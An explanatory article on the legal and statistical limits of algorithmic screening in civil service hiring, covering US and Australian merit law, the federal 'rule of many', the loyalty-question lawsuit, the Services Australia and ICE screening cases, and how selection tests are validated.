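# Legal and fairness limits on algorithmic screening in civil service employment

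## What does merit-based hiring require, and where do automated tools enter?

Algorithmic screening in civil service employment is the use of software to reject, score, rank or summarise applicants for government jobs before a person selects among them. The software can be as simple as an automatically scored multiple-choice questionnaire or as complex as a language model that reads résumés and awards points. Private companies buy similar products, but a government that uses them must also appoint on merit and respect applicants' constitutional rights, and an outside body can often examine how it chose.

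Most of these duties are far older than the software. They grew out of a long fight over who should get government jobs.

### From patronage to examination

For much of the nineteenth century, the party that won the US presidency gave federal jobs to its supporters, dismissed the other side's clerks and took a cut of its appointees' salaries to pay for the next campaign. In 1881 Charles Guiteau, who believed the Republicans owed him a consular post, shot President James Garfield, and Garfield's death gave reformers the support in Congress that they had lacked. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced open competitive examinations for roughly a tenth of federal jobs and barred officials from firing those employees for refusing to give money to a party. In Britain, the Northcote–Trevelyan report had already recommended replacing appointment by connection with examinations in 1854, and open competition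 became the usual route into the civil service from 1870.

Reformers wanted examinations to find people who could do the work and to keep politicians out of hiring decisions. A modern screening tool can fail at either aim. It may predict performance badly, or predict it well from factors the state should not consider.

The merit principle is the rule that public jobs go to people by relative ability, knowledge and skill after fair and open competition. Because the standard is relative, an agency has to compare candidates with one another and cannot simply take the first person who meets a minimum standard. In US law, the principle is in section 2301 of title 5 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. The same section calls for fair treatment without regard to politics, race, sex, age or disability, and for proper regard for applicants' privacy and constitutional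 rights. Applicants cannot sue directly under these principles, which are enforced through section 2302. That section lists prohibited personnel practices, including discrimination by political affiliation and the breach of any rule that implements the merit principles.

Under Australia's Public Service Act 1999, an appointment is based on merit if all eligible members of the community had a reasonable chance to apply and the agency compared applicants' work-related qualities with those the job genuinely needs. Britain's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires selection for the civil service to be on merit, on the basis of fair and open competition.

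### One federal vacancy, step by step

The competitive service is the part of the US government that fills its jobs by open examination. JD Supra's *How Hiring Works* (2023) divides hiring for an ordinary post there into assessment, certification (drawing up the list of people a manager may choose from) and selection. An applicant can be eliminated before any of these stages.

Before announcing a vacancy, the agency studies what the job involves, a step called a job analysis that federal regulation requires (5 CFR 300.103). It uses the analysis to write the minimum qualifications and a crediting plan, which sets out how many points each kind of evidence earns. It then posts the vacancy on USAJOBS, the government's jobs site. Language models can draft all of this text. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from the director of the Office of Personnel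 Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, lists such drafting among the common uses of AI. Drafting does not itself reject anyone, but a careless requirement in the draft will exclude applicants when the agency applies it.

Applicants must show that they meet minimum qualifications, such as a certain degree or a year of specialised experience. This is a pass-or-fail check, so any tool that decides it rejects people. The crudest tool, a keyword filter, searches résumés for set words and rejects applicants who lack them, including some who did the work but described it differently. A language model handles paraphrase better. It can summarise a résumé by pulling out the relevant lines for an official to check, or go further and propose which applicants to reject. OPM guidance from September 2025, listed in its *Merit Hiring Plan Resources*, also limits résumés to two pages, which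 leaves applicants less room to include the right wording.

At the assessment stage, agencies for years usually relied on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills and software added up the points. These were cheap, but they rewarded confidence at least as much as competence. In May 2025 the White House and OPM issued the Merit Hiring Plan, which directed agencies to stop using such questionnaires to rate or rank applicants from 30 September 2025. OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* (2026) restates this change. The main replacement is scored tests, in which all applicants answer the same kind of questions and are marked against a fixed key. When the plan came out, OPM's own testing platform, USA Hire, had validated tests for 135 job series (families of similar occupations). A newer option is the AI interviewer, software that questions applicants by text,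 voice or video and scores their answers. If a test or interview has a pass mark, applicants who score below it are rejected; otherwise, the score is only used in the next step.

The agency then ranks the qualified applicants. A résumé matcher can do this by calculating how closely each résumé resembles the job description. A language model can instead award points for each element of the crediting plan, as a human rater would. This second method can produce a score that an official can trace to a line of the plan and a line of the application, while a similarity figure alone gives the official little to check.

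**Veterans' preference.** US law changes the raw ranking in federal hiring by giving many veterans an advantage, usually five or ten points added to a passing score. OPM's *Rule of Many FAQs* describe two further adjustments. Veterans with a service-connected disability rating of 10% or more go to the top of the list whatever their score, except for scientific and professional posts at grade GS-9 or above. Veterans also rank ahead of non-veterans with the same final score. Any ranking software has to apply these rules correctly, because Congress has decided that hiring should not depend on relative skill alone.

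The list of eligible candidates is officially called the certificate, and only people on it can get the job. Until recently, an agency that ranked applicants by number had to choose from the top three names, under the "rule of three". Many agencies avoided this by using category rating, sorting applicants into broad quality groups without individual scores and choosing from the best group. Nextgov's *OPM implements years-in-the-making update to federal hiring process* (2025) reports that this gave managers more people to choose from, but they could hardly tell apart the applicants within a group.

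Congress abolished the rule of three in a 2018 defence act, and the replacement is the "rule of many". The final regulation, OPM's *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring Through Candidate Ranking in the Competitive and Excepted Service* (2025), took effect on 7 November 2025, and agencies had until 9 March 2026 to comply in full. Applicants still receive numerical scores, but the agency now sends forward a "sufficient number" of names, never fewer than three, and the manager may pick any of them. There are four ways to fix the number:

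- a cut score (the score below which an applicant is rejected) that testing experts set from the assessment and the job analysis
- a cut score based on business necessity
- a fixed number of names from the top of the list
- a fixed percentage from the top of the list

The agency must choose one before it announces the vacancy and document the choice. Category rating remains lawful, though the Interior Business Center's *Rule of Many* page describes the new method as preferred.

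At this step, sorting applicants becomes rejecting them. Suppose 400 people apply, 250 meet the minimum qualifications, and the agency has said it will refer the top 10% of those 250, or 25 people. The twenty-sixth person is qualified and has not been screened out, but no manager can choose that person for the job. If a language model supplied the scores, a fraction of a point may determine who is twenty-fifth and who is twenty-sixth. Calling such a tool mere "decision support" overlooks that the cutoff uses its scores to exclude qualified applicants.

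**Selection.** The hiring manager reads the certificate, usually interviews candidates, and chooses whom to hire. Software at this stage mostly summarises each application or writes a short rationale for why a candidate matches the post. It may also check the file for missing documents before the final offer. The summaries don't formally reject anyone, but a busy manager with 25 files may read little else.

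A manager must submit a formal request with reasons to pass over a veteran in favour of a non-veteran lower on the list. However, the manager may drop a candidate after genuinely considering that person for three separate appointments and lawfully choosing someone else each time. According to OPM's *Rule of Many and Veterans Preference*, this also applies to veterans and requires a record of each consideration, but no ruling from OPM.

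### What binds a public employer and not a private one

Government employers face constitutional limits on hiring that private firms do not. A city or state that screens applicants must satisfy the equal protection clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, and federal agencies must meet the same requirement under the Fifth. The First Amendment also limits what any of these employers may hold against an applicant. A private firm may hire the owner's relatives, fill a job without advertising it and, in most US states, prefer people who share the founder's politics. Both public and private employers must obey anti-discrimination statutes such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

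Civil service hiring is also subject to merit statutes and records laws. Under the Freedom of Information Act and its state counterparts, outsiders can ask how an agency hires, and under the Privacy Act, federal applicants can ask for the records an agency keeps on them. Both have exceptions, notably for test material and trade secrets, which matter a good deal when a vendor owns the scoring model. Finally, civil service hiring has its own review bodies. The US has the Merit Systems Protection Board, the Office of Special Counsel (which investigates prohibited personnel practices) and many state and city civil service commissions. Australia has a Merit Protection Commissioner, and in Britain the Civil Service Commission hears complaints about recruitment.

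This does not give candidates a general right to have decisions reviewed. When a commenter on the rule of many proposed that agencies set up an ombudsman to investigate candidates' complaints, OPM declined. It reasoned that the rule of three had operated for decades without one, that agencies already record removals in a case file they must audit, and that candidates can always ask what became of their applications. It also worried that the requirement would discourage agencies from using the new flexibility.

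A recent lawsuit over federal job applications invokes the constitutional limit. The Merit Hiring Plan added four short essay questions to the applications, including one that invited applicants to explain how they would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and to name one or two that mattered to them. Critics called it the "loyalty question", and three unions sued in November 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*, the unions relied on the Supreme Court's patronage cases, including *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), which bars government from making party loyalty a condition of hiring for ordinary posts. The unions' lawyers counted more than 70,000 federal job postings that had carried the question.

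On 11 September 2026, Judge George O'Toole of the federal district court in Boston halted the question. He thought applicants could reasonably read it as a probe of their politics. OPM had argued that the question was optional and that nobody could base a hiring decision on political beliefs. The applicant instructions that OPM sent to agencies did say that answers were neither required nor scored. Applicants also had to certify that they had written the answers without AI. Raymond (2026) reported in *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants* that the form had gone to people applying to be crane operators and nuclear materials couriers.

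The ruling rests on narrower legal ground than much of the commentary on merit and neutrality suggests. O'Toole found that the question probably violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which courts set aside unlawful agency action, because it infringed the First Amendment right to free speech. The merit statute supported this finding, because federal law already forbids hiring for these jobs by political affiliation and the government therefore had no legitimate interest in asking. *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications* (Bracken, 2026) also quotes O'Toole as saying that the question was "not narrowly tailored".

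The order is a stay, a temporary halt that lasts until the court decides otherwise, not a final judgment. O'Toole concluded that the court could not stop agencies from considering answers they already held, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications*. Two weeks later, OPM had a substitute essay question in place. *Following court order, OPM replaces "favorite EO" question for jobseekers* (Wagner, 2026) describes it as less about applicants' politics and more about whether they can follow instructions. This matters for the design of screening tools because a public employer can break the law just by asking a question, before any person or program has scored the answer.

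### Why agencies want to automate

Officials cite time more than any other pressure. Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that federal hiring takes 87 days on average and that the Merit Hiring Plan set a target of 80. Starr argues that slow hiring also harms people, such as applicants who give up and take other jobs, and that agency incentives discourage the use of AI, because a personnel officer who tries it bears the blame if it goes wrong while another office benefits from a faster hire. That seems right, but the average is only a week above the target, and Starr does not break the 87 days down by stage, so it is unclear how much of that time is spent reading résumés, which AI could speed up, rather than on steps such as background checks, which faster résumé reading would not shorten.

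Agencies also have fewer people to read applications. Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026) describes OPM's push in the context of the loss of thousands of federal workers the year before.

The number of applicants is the third pressure and the hardest to measure, since Starr's case for AI includes no count of applications. But recent reforms have made each application more work to assess. The self-rating questionnaire was itself a form of automation. Now that it is gone, a test, an expert or a model has to judge what applicants used to declare. The rule of many requires fine numerical distinctions among everyone who qualifies. Agencies are also pooling their hiring. Government-wide goals reported by CDO Magazine include giving every external candidate a validated technical assessment and filling at least 60% of competitive-service hires from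 shared certificates, which are lists that one agency draws up and others can use. Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that OPM had 3,529 qualified candidates available in June 2026 through its own cross-government recruitment, more than half of them in technology.

Pooling spares applicants from applying repeatedly for the same kind of job, and it spreads the cost of a good test across many vacancies. But it also spreads the effects of mistakes. If a keyword filter wrongly drops someone from one agency's vacancy, that person loses a chance at one job, whereas the same error on a shared list shuts them out of every agency that hires from it.

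## What has happened when public employers used automated screening?

Services Australia, which pays the country's pensions and welfare benefits, began filling jobs from a shared list of this kind in 2021. An independent official later re-examined some of the selections, so the evidence is firmer than in most cases.

### Services Australia's bulk round

In December 2020 Services Australia advertised jobs at two grades, APS 5 and APS 6, in many locations under a single vacancy number, and received about 18,000 applications. Normally a panel of officials reads the applications and interviews a shortlist, which is slow and takes staff away from other work. The agency instead paid a recruitment contractor to run the whole selection online.

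The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) describes the process. Applicants took a series of assessments, including psychometric tests (standardised measures of ability or personality), questionnaires and recorded video answers to set questions. Software marked some of these automatically, and some of the techniques were "AI-assisted". Applicants had to reach the pass mark on each assessment to continue, and no panel culled or interviewed them. Their rating on the last assessment determined whether they entered a pool of approved candidates, and at which grade.

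From August 2021, Services Australia filled vacancies from the pool, promoting 747 existing public servants. Unsuccessful colleagues could ask the Merit Protection Commissioner to have a committee compare them with the person promoted. The commissioner's office received 279 requests about this round, and the two-person team that handled such requests fell behind. Services Australia, whose decisions were under review, paid for two extra staff there in the first half of 2022.

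The committees reviewed 115 of the 747 promotions, upheld 104 and overturned 11. They could overturn a promotion only if someone who had asked for the review had shown more merit than the person promoted. Across all other recruitment rounds in the public service that year, committees reviewed 154 promotions and overturned one.

That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the year's 12 reversals had been spread at random among all 269 reviewed promotions, the probability of 11 or more falling in this round would have been less than one in a thousand. This calculation assumes the decisions were independent, which isn't quite right because 16 committees handled the 115 cases in batches. Even so, the commissioner at the time, Linda Waugh, had good grounds to conclude that the process had not always picked the strongest candidates.

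The rate of 11 in 115, or 9.6%, can't be applied to all 747 promotions to infer that about 71 were wrong. A promotion came before a committee only if a passed-over employee contested it, and employees who do so are probably stronger candidates than the average person who failed. This would make the error rate higher among reviewed promotions than among the rest.

Other features of the review would make it too low. A committee compared the winner only with the people who had asked for a review. If a better candidate had failed the questionnaire and not asked for one, the promotion stood. Applicants from outside the public service could not ask at all. An upheld promotion therefore means only that the winner was better than those who asked for a review, not that the winner was the best applicant.

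The committees also had evidence that the online process had never gathered. They read referees' reports and statements that the candidates had written for the review, and they could hold interviews. A committee could therefore prefer another candidate even where the software had scored every answer correctly. Such a reversal is evidence that the process was badly designed, but not that the score was miscalculated.

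The commissioner's figures show that at least 11 of the 747 promotions, or 1.5%, went to someone other than the best candidate who applied. They can't be used to calculate an upper limit, and they cover only the people who were promoted. A poor test does most of its damage at the early pass marks, where it turns away people who could have done the job, but the figures do not include how many applicants failed at each step.

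The cause is also unclear, because Waugh's report does not name the contractor or explain what the AI component did. The fault may have been in the AI, an ordinary psychometric test or the pass marks. A human marker using the same pass marks might have done no better. In meetings with the agency, Waugh's office concentrated on the overall design, including whether the techniques measured qualities the jobs required and how the process combined the results to judge suitability. Services Australia reviewed its recruitment and changed it for future rounds.

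In December 2024 Rebecca Fawcett of the Community and Public Sector Union offered a more specific explanation. She told a parliamentary committee that Services Australia had ruled out workers with proven records because their videos or written applications "failed to use language that the algorithm was searching for". The Canberra Times' *Public Sector AI Hiring Practices Under Scrutiny in the Australian Public Service* (2024) connected her remark to the bulk round. Waugh had written nothing about missing words, so this explanation rests only on the union's claim. The agency replied that its staff made all recruitment decisions and that it did not use AI to screen résumés or assess video interviews. Its reply was in the present tense, which leaves open how the contractor marked the videos three years earlier.

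The union had also surveyed about 1,800 public servants, 640 of whom worked at Services Australia. A third of those 640 said they had been through a recruitment process that used AI, and about 137 of them, or two-thirds, reported problems with it. I would not rely on these numbers, since a union survey about AI is likely to attract people with complaints, and respondents may not have known what software had assessed them.

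The agency itself had noticed that candidates sometimes assume AI is at work when a program is only recording them.

### The tools that came next

Services Australia kept using automated scoring. In a pilot for lower grades, it ran 13 recruitment processes through Vervoe, a commercial skills-testing platform. Its recruitment team explained the method in *Consideration of Recruitment Tools, Vervoe and CriteriaCorp* (2024), a paper in which it asked the agency's data ethics committee to endorse the tools.

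Staff who know the job write the questions and decide what a good answer contains. They then mark a batch of completed assessments by hand to train the software to recognise good, middling and poor answers, and keep marking until they are satisfied that it scores as they would. The software then scores everyone, and staff check a sample, which may be 20 of the highest-rated responses, 20 of the lowest and some from the middle. If they find anomalies, they train it further. The team told the committee that the software does not look for keywords, contrary to the union's allegation, though nothing connects Vervoe to the 2020 round.

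The agency had safeguards. It had switched off some features, including one that factored in how quickly a candidate answered, and its rules forbid using a single tool as the sole assessment. The second recruitment product in the paper, CriteriaCorp's video interview, only records candidates, and human panels assess the recordings.

The sampling is less reassuring. Some of these rounds attract 10,000 applicants, and the sample covers only the 20 best and 20 worst responses. Checking these is a good way to catch a gross malfunction but a poor way to catch small scoring errors near the pass mark, which matter most because they change the outcome. The check also shows only whether the software agrees with the staff who trained it.

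In a planning-stage assessment form for the same tools, Services Australia (2025) estimated that they would affect 10,000 people or more and confirmed that applicants could not opt out and still compete. Staff ticked "none of the above" when asked which groups the tools would affect disproportionately, but also ticked poor literacy and lack of a smart device among the reasons people might be excluded. They did not answer the questions about how well the model performs, what would make the agency suspend it and whether it has any known algorithmic bias. They may have answered these later, but the recruitment team was already asking for blanket approval of similar tools so that each new one would not need its own review.

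### ICE and the word "officer"

In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was trying to hire 10,000 new officers by the end of the year. Recruits who already had police experience could take four weeks of online training. Everyone else needed eight weeks at a federal academy in Georgia, which included immigration law classes, firearms training and fitness tests. ICE used an AI tool to sort recruits into these two groups based on their résumés.

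The AI tool that ICE used to screen résumés misclassified many recruits, according to NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026). Two law enforcement officials said that it had flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers. On this account, the tool behaved like a crude keyword filter. ICE found the mistake in mid-autumn, more than a month into the recruitment drive, and staff began reviewing new recruits' résumés by hand.

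The explanation about the word "officer" rests on the two officials, who spoke anonymously, but the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, confirmed the error itself. A spokesperson called it a "technological snag" that had affected about 200 hires, and said that they had then reported to the academy for full training and that nobody had gone on enforcement duty without appropriate training. The two officials gave a weaker assurance, that the recruits had probably received further instruction at their field offices. It was unclear whether any of the recruits had begun making immigration arrests when The Independent published *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, before the department had replied to that paper.

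It is unclear how often the tool made this mistake, because neither the department nor the officials said how many people it had sent to the short course by the time ICE caught the problem. Two hundred people is less than 2% of the 12,000 officers ICE later announced it had hired, but most of those officers may never have gone through the faulty version of the tool. It is also unclear whether the tool made the reverse mistake and sent experienced police to the academy because their résumés said "deputy" or "trooper".

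Because this error put ICE recruits on the wrong track without rejecting them, they had no injury to complain of and little reason to report it. They got a job, a signing bonus and a shorter course, whereas employees who had lost a promotion at Services Australia had a reason to object and a way to do so. Comparing the pass rates of different groups might not have exposed the error either, since the harm fell on colleagues and on the public, who depend on officers knowing the law and how to handle a gun.

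ICE's other hiring checks were also weak. Foley (2026), in *ICE whistleblower warned of 'unprecedented lowering of standards' during hiring spree*, reported a supervisor's complaint that ICE was making final job offers before it had finished fingerprinting, identity verification and credit checks. The department's internal watchdog concluded in December 2026 that the department had moved too quickly to hire and train deportation officers, according to Scripps News' *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training, watchdog finds* (2026). CBS News' *ICE mandates additional training for new hires after backlash* reports that ICE has since lengthened its training and scrapped a shortened process for new officers. The résumé tool was one weak step in a rushed system, so the software was not to blame for everything that went wrong.

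### Tests and AI interviews for the Tech Force

The US Tech Force, launched in December 2025, recruits early-career technologists into federal agencies for two years. OPM assesses the applicants and draws up a shared list from which agencies hire, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Applicants have faced two kinds of automated tool, both from the company CodeSignal.

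The U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used an online skills test to replace applicants' ratings of their own abilities. In *How OPM is replacing self-reported skills with technical skill assessments*, the company CodeSignal reports that about 80% of the people who passed the test also passed a screening interview, and about 55% of those passed a technical interview. So about 44 of every 100 people who passed the test reached a hiring manager.

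Those encouraging numbers cannot show that the test works without evidence of how people who failed it would have done in the same interviews. If 44 in 100 of them would also have passed the interviews, the test only reduced the number of candidates. CodeSignal does not say how many people took the test, how many failed or how pass rates differed between groups, and it has a commercial interest in presenting this customer as a success.

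The other tool is an AI interviewer. In early September 2026, CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported, citing unnamed US officials, that the government would begin trying it on Tech Force applicants within days. The software asks each applicant standardised questions, then records and summarises the conversation, and hiring managers can review the material later. That description includes no scoring or automatic rejection.

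The software's influence on the outcome depends on whether managers listen to the recordings. If they read only the summaries, an applicant may lose the job because a summary left out their best answer, even if the software never scored them. The officials did not say whether managers were expected to listen to the recordings, or whether they would receive every applicant's.

No published results from the interviews address these questions, but some hiring figures are available. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported Kupor's statement in November 2026 that about 500 engineers had started work, against a goal of 1,000 for the first group. Only about 60 had started by June. The increase should not be credited to AI interviews, since OPM had been sending candidates to agencies since April and had already hired about 200 by May. Officials also complained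 of delays that an AI interviewer does not shorten. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed slow onboarding, and the director of a federal cloud-security programme blamed veterans' preference.

The lack of results matters beyond the Tech Force because OPM is using the programme as a pilot for broader hiring reform, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *OPM Extends Tech Force Deadline as Program Tests New Federal Hiring Model*. Government Executive reported in August 2026 that OPM was also exploring AI tools for USAJOBS and for USA Staffing, the software agencies use to manage hiring. OPM had not yet publicly explained how its central assessment of Tech Force applicants would work when the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* examined the programme.

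### How little the published record can settle

Nobody knows how many public employers screen applicants with automated tools. The best count for Australia comes from a 2022 survey, in which 15 of 66 federal agencies said that they had used AI-assisted or automated recruitment tools in the previous 12 months, according to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Guidance material for using AI-assisted and automated technologies in public sector recruitment*. The agencies most often named saved time as the benefit. Most of those that had stopped using such tools said the main reason was that the tools were not working as intended. The guidance does not say how many agencies had stopped, and the number may be very small.

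Official lists of AI systems are an imperfect guide to automated screening. When a parliamentary committee asked Services Australia what AI it used, the agency named software that reads forms, routes telephone calls and answers customers' questions. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* reproduces that list, which includes no recruitment tools, even though AI was helping to decide who worked at the agency and its own staff had described Vervoe's scoring as machine learning. Perhaps the agency took the question to be about services to the public, or left out software that a contractor operates. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but the entries describe each tool and its purpose without recording how applicants fared.

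The cases that become public are not a representative sample. The Services Australia reversals are known because Waugh had to report to parliament each year, and the ICE error because two officials talked to a reporter without permission. In Italy, teachers went to court over an algorithm that had assigned them to schools. A tool that turns away good applicants leaves no such record if they never learn why they failed, and a tool that works well gives nobody a reason to investigate. The number of known failures is therefore a poor guide to how often these tools fail.

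The published accounts of these cases don't show whether software picks better public servants than a panel does, or whether it disadvantages some groups. To answer the first question, an agency would have to assess the same applicants with both methods and then track how well the people chosen by each performed. The commissioner's guidance recommends the first of these steps, running a new tool alongside the old method. To answer the second question, the agency would have to publish selection rates by race, sex, age and disability. None appear in Waugh's report, Services Australia's papers, the reporting on ICE or CodeSignal's account of the Tech Force. Holding Redlich, an Australian law firm, notes that there have been no reported Australian cases of discrimination by a biased AI recruitment system. This is weak evidence that the systems are fair, because without selection rates an applicant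 who suspects bias has almost nothing to show a court.

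## How can an agency show that a screening score is related to the job?

An agency could compare selection rates to see whether a tool rejects one group more often than another, but the merit principle also requires that the applicants it passes be better at the work, which those rates don't measure. In testing, validation means gathering evidence that a score reflects or predicts the ability to do the job. It begins with a job analysis, because the agency has to describe what the job involves before it can decide what the score should predict.

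### What federal agencies must still show

Federal agencies must follow section 300.103 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a rule that dates from 1975. eCFR's *Basic requirements*, as it read in June 2026, requires every employment practice to rest on a job analysis that identifies the job's basic duties, the knowledge, skills and abilities they require, and the factors that matter in evaluating candidates. The practice must also have a "rational relationship" to performance in the job, and the agency must show that professionals developed it properly. An agency may test applicants for a higher-level job than the vacant one only if the vacant post is a training post or the first step towards the higher one, and if the great majority of recruits can expect to reach the higher post within a reasonable time.

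A personnel specialist usually starts with the position description and identifies the major duties, then the abilities they require, then the criteria for rating candidates, according to Graduate School USA's *Key Steps and Legal Considerations in Understanding Job Analysis*. One analysis can cover a whole occupation. For information technology jobs, OPM supplies a list of competencies, and the agency uses job analysis to confirm that the list fits its vacancy.

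Until 31 July 2026, section 300.103 also required agencies to follow the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Four federal bodies adopted these in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The Guidelines call for validation when a selection procedure has adverse impact, meaning that one group is selected at a markedly lower rate even though the same rule applies to everyone. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines were unlawful, and OPM (2026) then removed references to them from its regulations through an interim rule, with 60 days for comment. OPM says it has kept the requirements that hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026), the EEOC's own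 copy of the Guidelines remained in force when the rule took effect. By October, however, the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind it, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

OPM deleted only one sentence, but federal agencies' main hiring regulation no longer points to a text that explains how much evidence they need for a selection tool. They still need evidence for every tool, because section 300.103 applies to all tests and crediting plans, whatever their effect on different groups. The Guidelines required validation only where a selection procedure had an adverse impact, but they cover samples, statistics and records in detail. Section 300.103 doesn't define "rational relationship" or "professionally developed".

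Professional standards fill some of this gap. The main ones are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of educators and psychologists last revised in 2014, and the *Principles* of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), whose members design employment tests. Both treat validity as a property of a particular use of a score. A typing test may be valid for choosing data-entry clerks and worthless for choosing their supervisor. In *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), SIOP opposed rescinding the Guidelines and asked for a modern replacement if the government went ahead. SIOP has an interest in the outcome because its members earn their living from validation. But the Guidelines' technical sections remain the most detailed federal account of the methods, and nothing in OPM's announcement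 stops an agency from using them as a manual.

### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose an agency hires claims examiners, who read medical and employment records, decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit, and explain the decision in writing. Under the Guidelines, the agency can justify a test for this job in three ways.

Content validation means showing that the test is a sample of the work. Experienced examiners list their tasks and rate how important each one is. The agency then builds a test from the most important tasks, perhaps by giving applicants a fictional file and asking them to write the decision letter. A panel of experts compares the test with the list. In 1975 the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a formula for this step. If *n* of *N* panel members call an item essential, its content validity ratio is (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2). An item that nine of ten experts call essential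 scores 0.8, and one that only five do scores zero.

The test passes if it represents a critical task, or the tasks that make up most of the important parts of the job, under conditions close to those of real work. This method is quick and cheap because the agency does not have to follow anyone's later performance, and the Guidelines limit it for that reason. Content validation cannot support a test of a trait such as personality, judgement or leadership, or of something that employees learn on the job. For past experience, which is what a résumé screener scores, the agency has to show that particular things the applicant did resemble particular things the new job requires. If ICE's résumé tool did look for the word "officer", it was matching titles and would not have met this requirement.

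Criterion-related validation means checking whether people with higher scores do better work. The agency chooses a measure of performance, called the criterion, such as how many of an examiner's decisions are reversed on appeal. Supervisors' ratings are allowed, but the agency has to design them carefully and make sure the test scores don't influence them. In a predictive study, the agency tests applicants, ideally hires without looking at the scores, and measures performance a year or so later. In a concurrent study, it tests current employees and compares their scores with their performance. A concurrent study is faster, but current employees have already learned the job and have little reason to try hard on the test.

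Either way, the agency calculates a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Zero means scores and performance have no linear relationship, and 1 means they rise together in a perfectly straight line. Under the Guidelines, a score generally counts as related to performance if a correlation that large would arise by chance no more than one time in twenty.

Construct validation is for tests of traits. If the agency wanted to use a questionnaire to measure conscientiousness, it would have to show that important parts of an examiner's job depend on that trait, and that the questionnaire measures it rather than skill at guessing which answers look good. It would then need at least one criterion-related study showing that more conscientious examiners do better work, so construct validation is rarely a shortcut. The Guidelines warn that it takes an arduous series of studies. An AI interviewer that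 scores "leadership" or "resilience" needs this kind of evidence. It can't rely on content validation just because the interview questions mention work.

### What a modest correlation is worth

A correlation of only 0.30 between score and job performance can still be quite useful when there are many applicants for each post. Suppose half of all applicants would succeed in the job and the agency hires the top 20% by score. About 67% of the recruits would succeed, compared with 50% if the score were unrelated to performance.

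The arithmetic assumes that scores and performance both follow bell curves. The average person in the top 20% scores 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so their expected performance is 0.30 × 1.4 = 0.42 standard deviations above the mean. Among people with the same score, performance has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.30²) = 0.95. The average recruit's expected performance is 0.42 / 0.95 = 0.44 of these smaller standard deviations above the line that separates success from failure, and about 67% of a bell curve centered there lies above the line. The psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables of these results in 1939.

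The result looks worse to applicants. If 500 people apply for 100 posts and 250 of them could do the job, the agency hires 67 of the 250 and rejects the other 183. Nearly half of the 400 people it turns away would have succeeded. The benefit also shrinks when most applicants are capable. If 90% of them would succeed, the same tool raises the success rate among recruits only from 90% to about 96%.

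Agencies must also show that the correlation is statistically significant, which depends heavily on the number of people in the study. The usual test multiplies the correlation *r* by √(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of people, and divides by √(1 − *r*²). With 60 hires, a correlation of 0.25 gives 1.97, just short of the 2.00 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 100 hires, the same correlation gives 2.56, well above the threshold. If the true correlation were 0.25, a study of 60 people would fail to reach significance about half the time, so a small agency can fail to show that a good test is related to the job.

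The opposite mistake, accepting a score that barely predicts success on the job, is easier to make with large data sets. Among 2,000 hires, a correlation of only 0.05 is statistically significant, although hiring the top 20% on such a score would raise the success rate from 50% to just 53%. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but call for close review of any procedure that has a low correlation from a large study and a large adverse impact.

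### Why data on hires mislead

These calculations use the correlation among all applicants, which agencies can rarely observe because only the people they hire have performance records. If an agency hires the top 20% by score, everyone in the study has a high score, and the small differences that remain do little to predict who performs better. A correlation of 0.30 among applicants would shrink to about 0.15 among these recruits. The agency would need roughly 180 of them for a correlation that small to be statistically significant.

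Statisticians call this range restriction and can correct for it, but they need to know how widely scores varied among all applicants and how the agency chose among them. An agency should therefore keep the scores of the people it rejected.

Researchers disagree about how much to correct these correlations. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research and put the correlation with job performance at 0.51, both for tests of general mental ability and for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions. In 2022, Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens argued in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* that earlier researchers had corrected too much. Those researchers had taken correction factors from studies of applicants and applied them to concurrent studies. But employers had usually not used the test in question to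 choose the employees in the concurrent studies, so those employees' scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores did. Sackett's team put the correlation for mental ability tests at 0.31. Structured interviews had the highest correlation, at 0.42, followed by tests of job knowledge at 0.40.

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth objected in 2023 that current employees were also selected, sometimes by methods closely related to the test, so leaving out the correction can understate a test's value. Sackett and colleagues replied that the effect is usually small in concurrent studies, and that researchers should not make a large correction without evidence for its size. A later analysis by Sackett and others, using only studies from this century, estimated a still lower correlation between mental ability tests and job performance, about 0.22.

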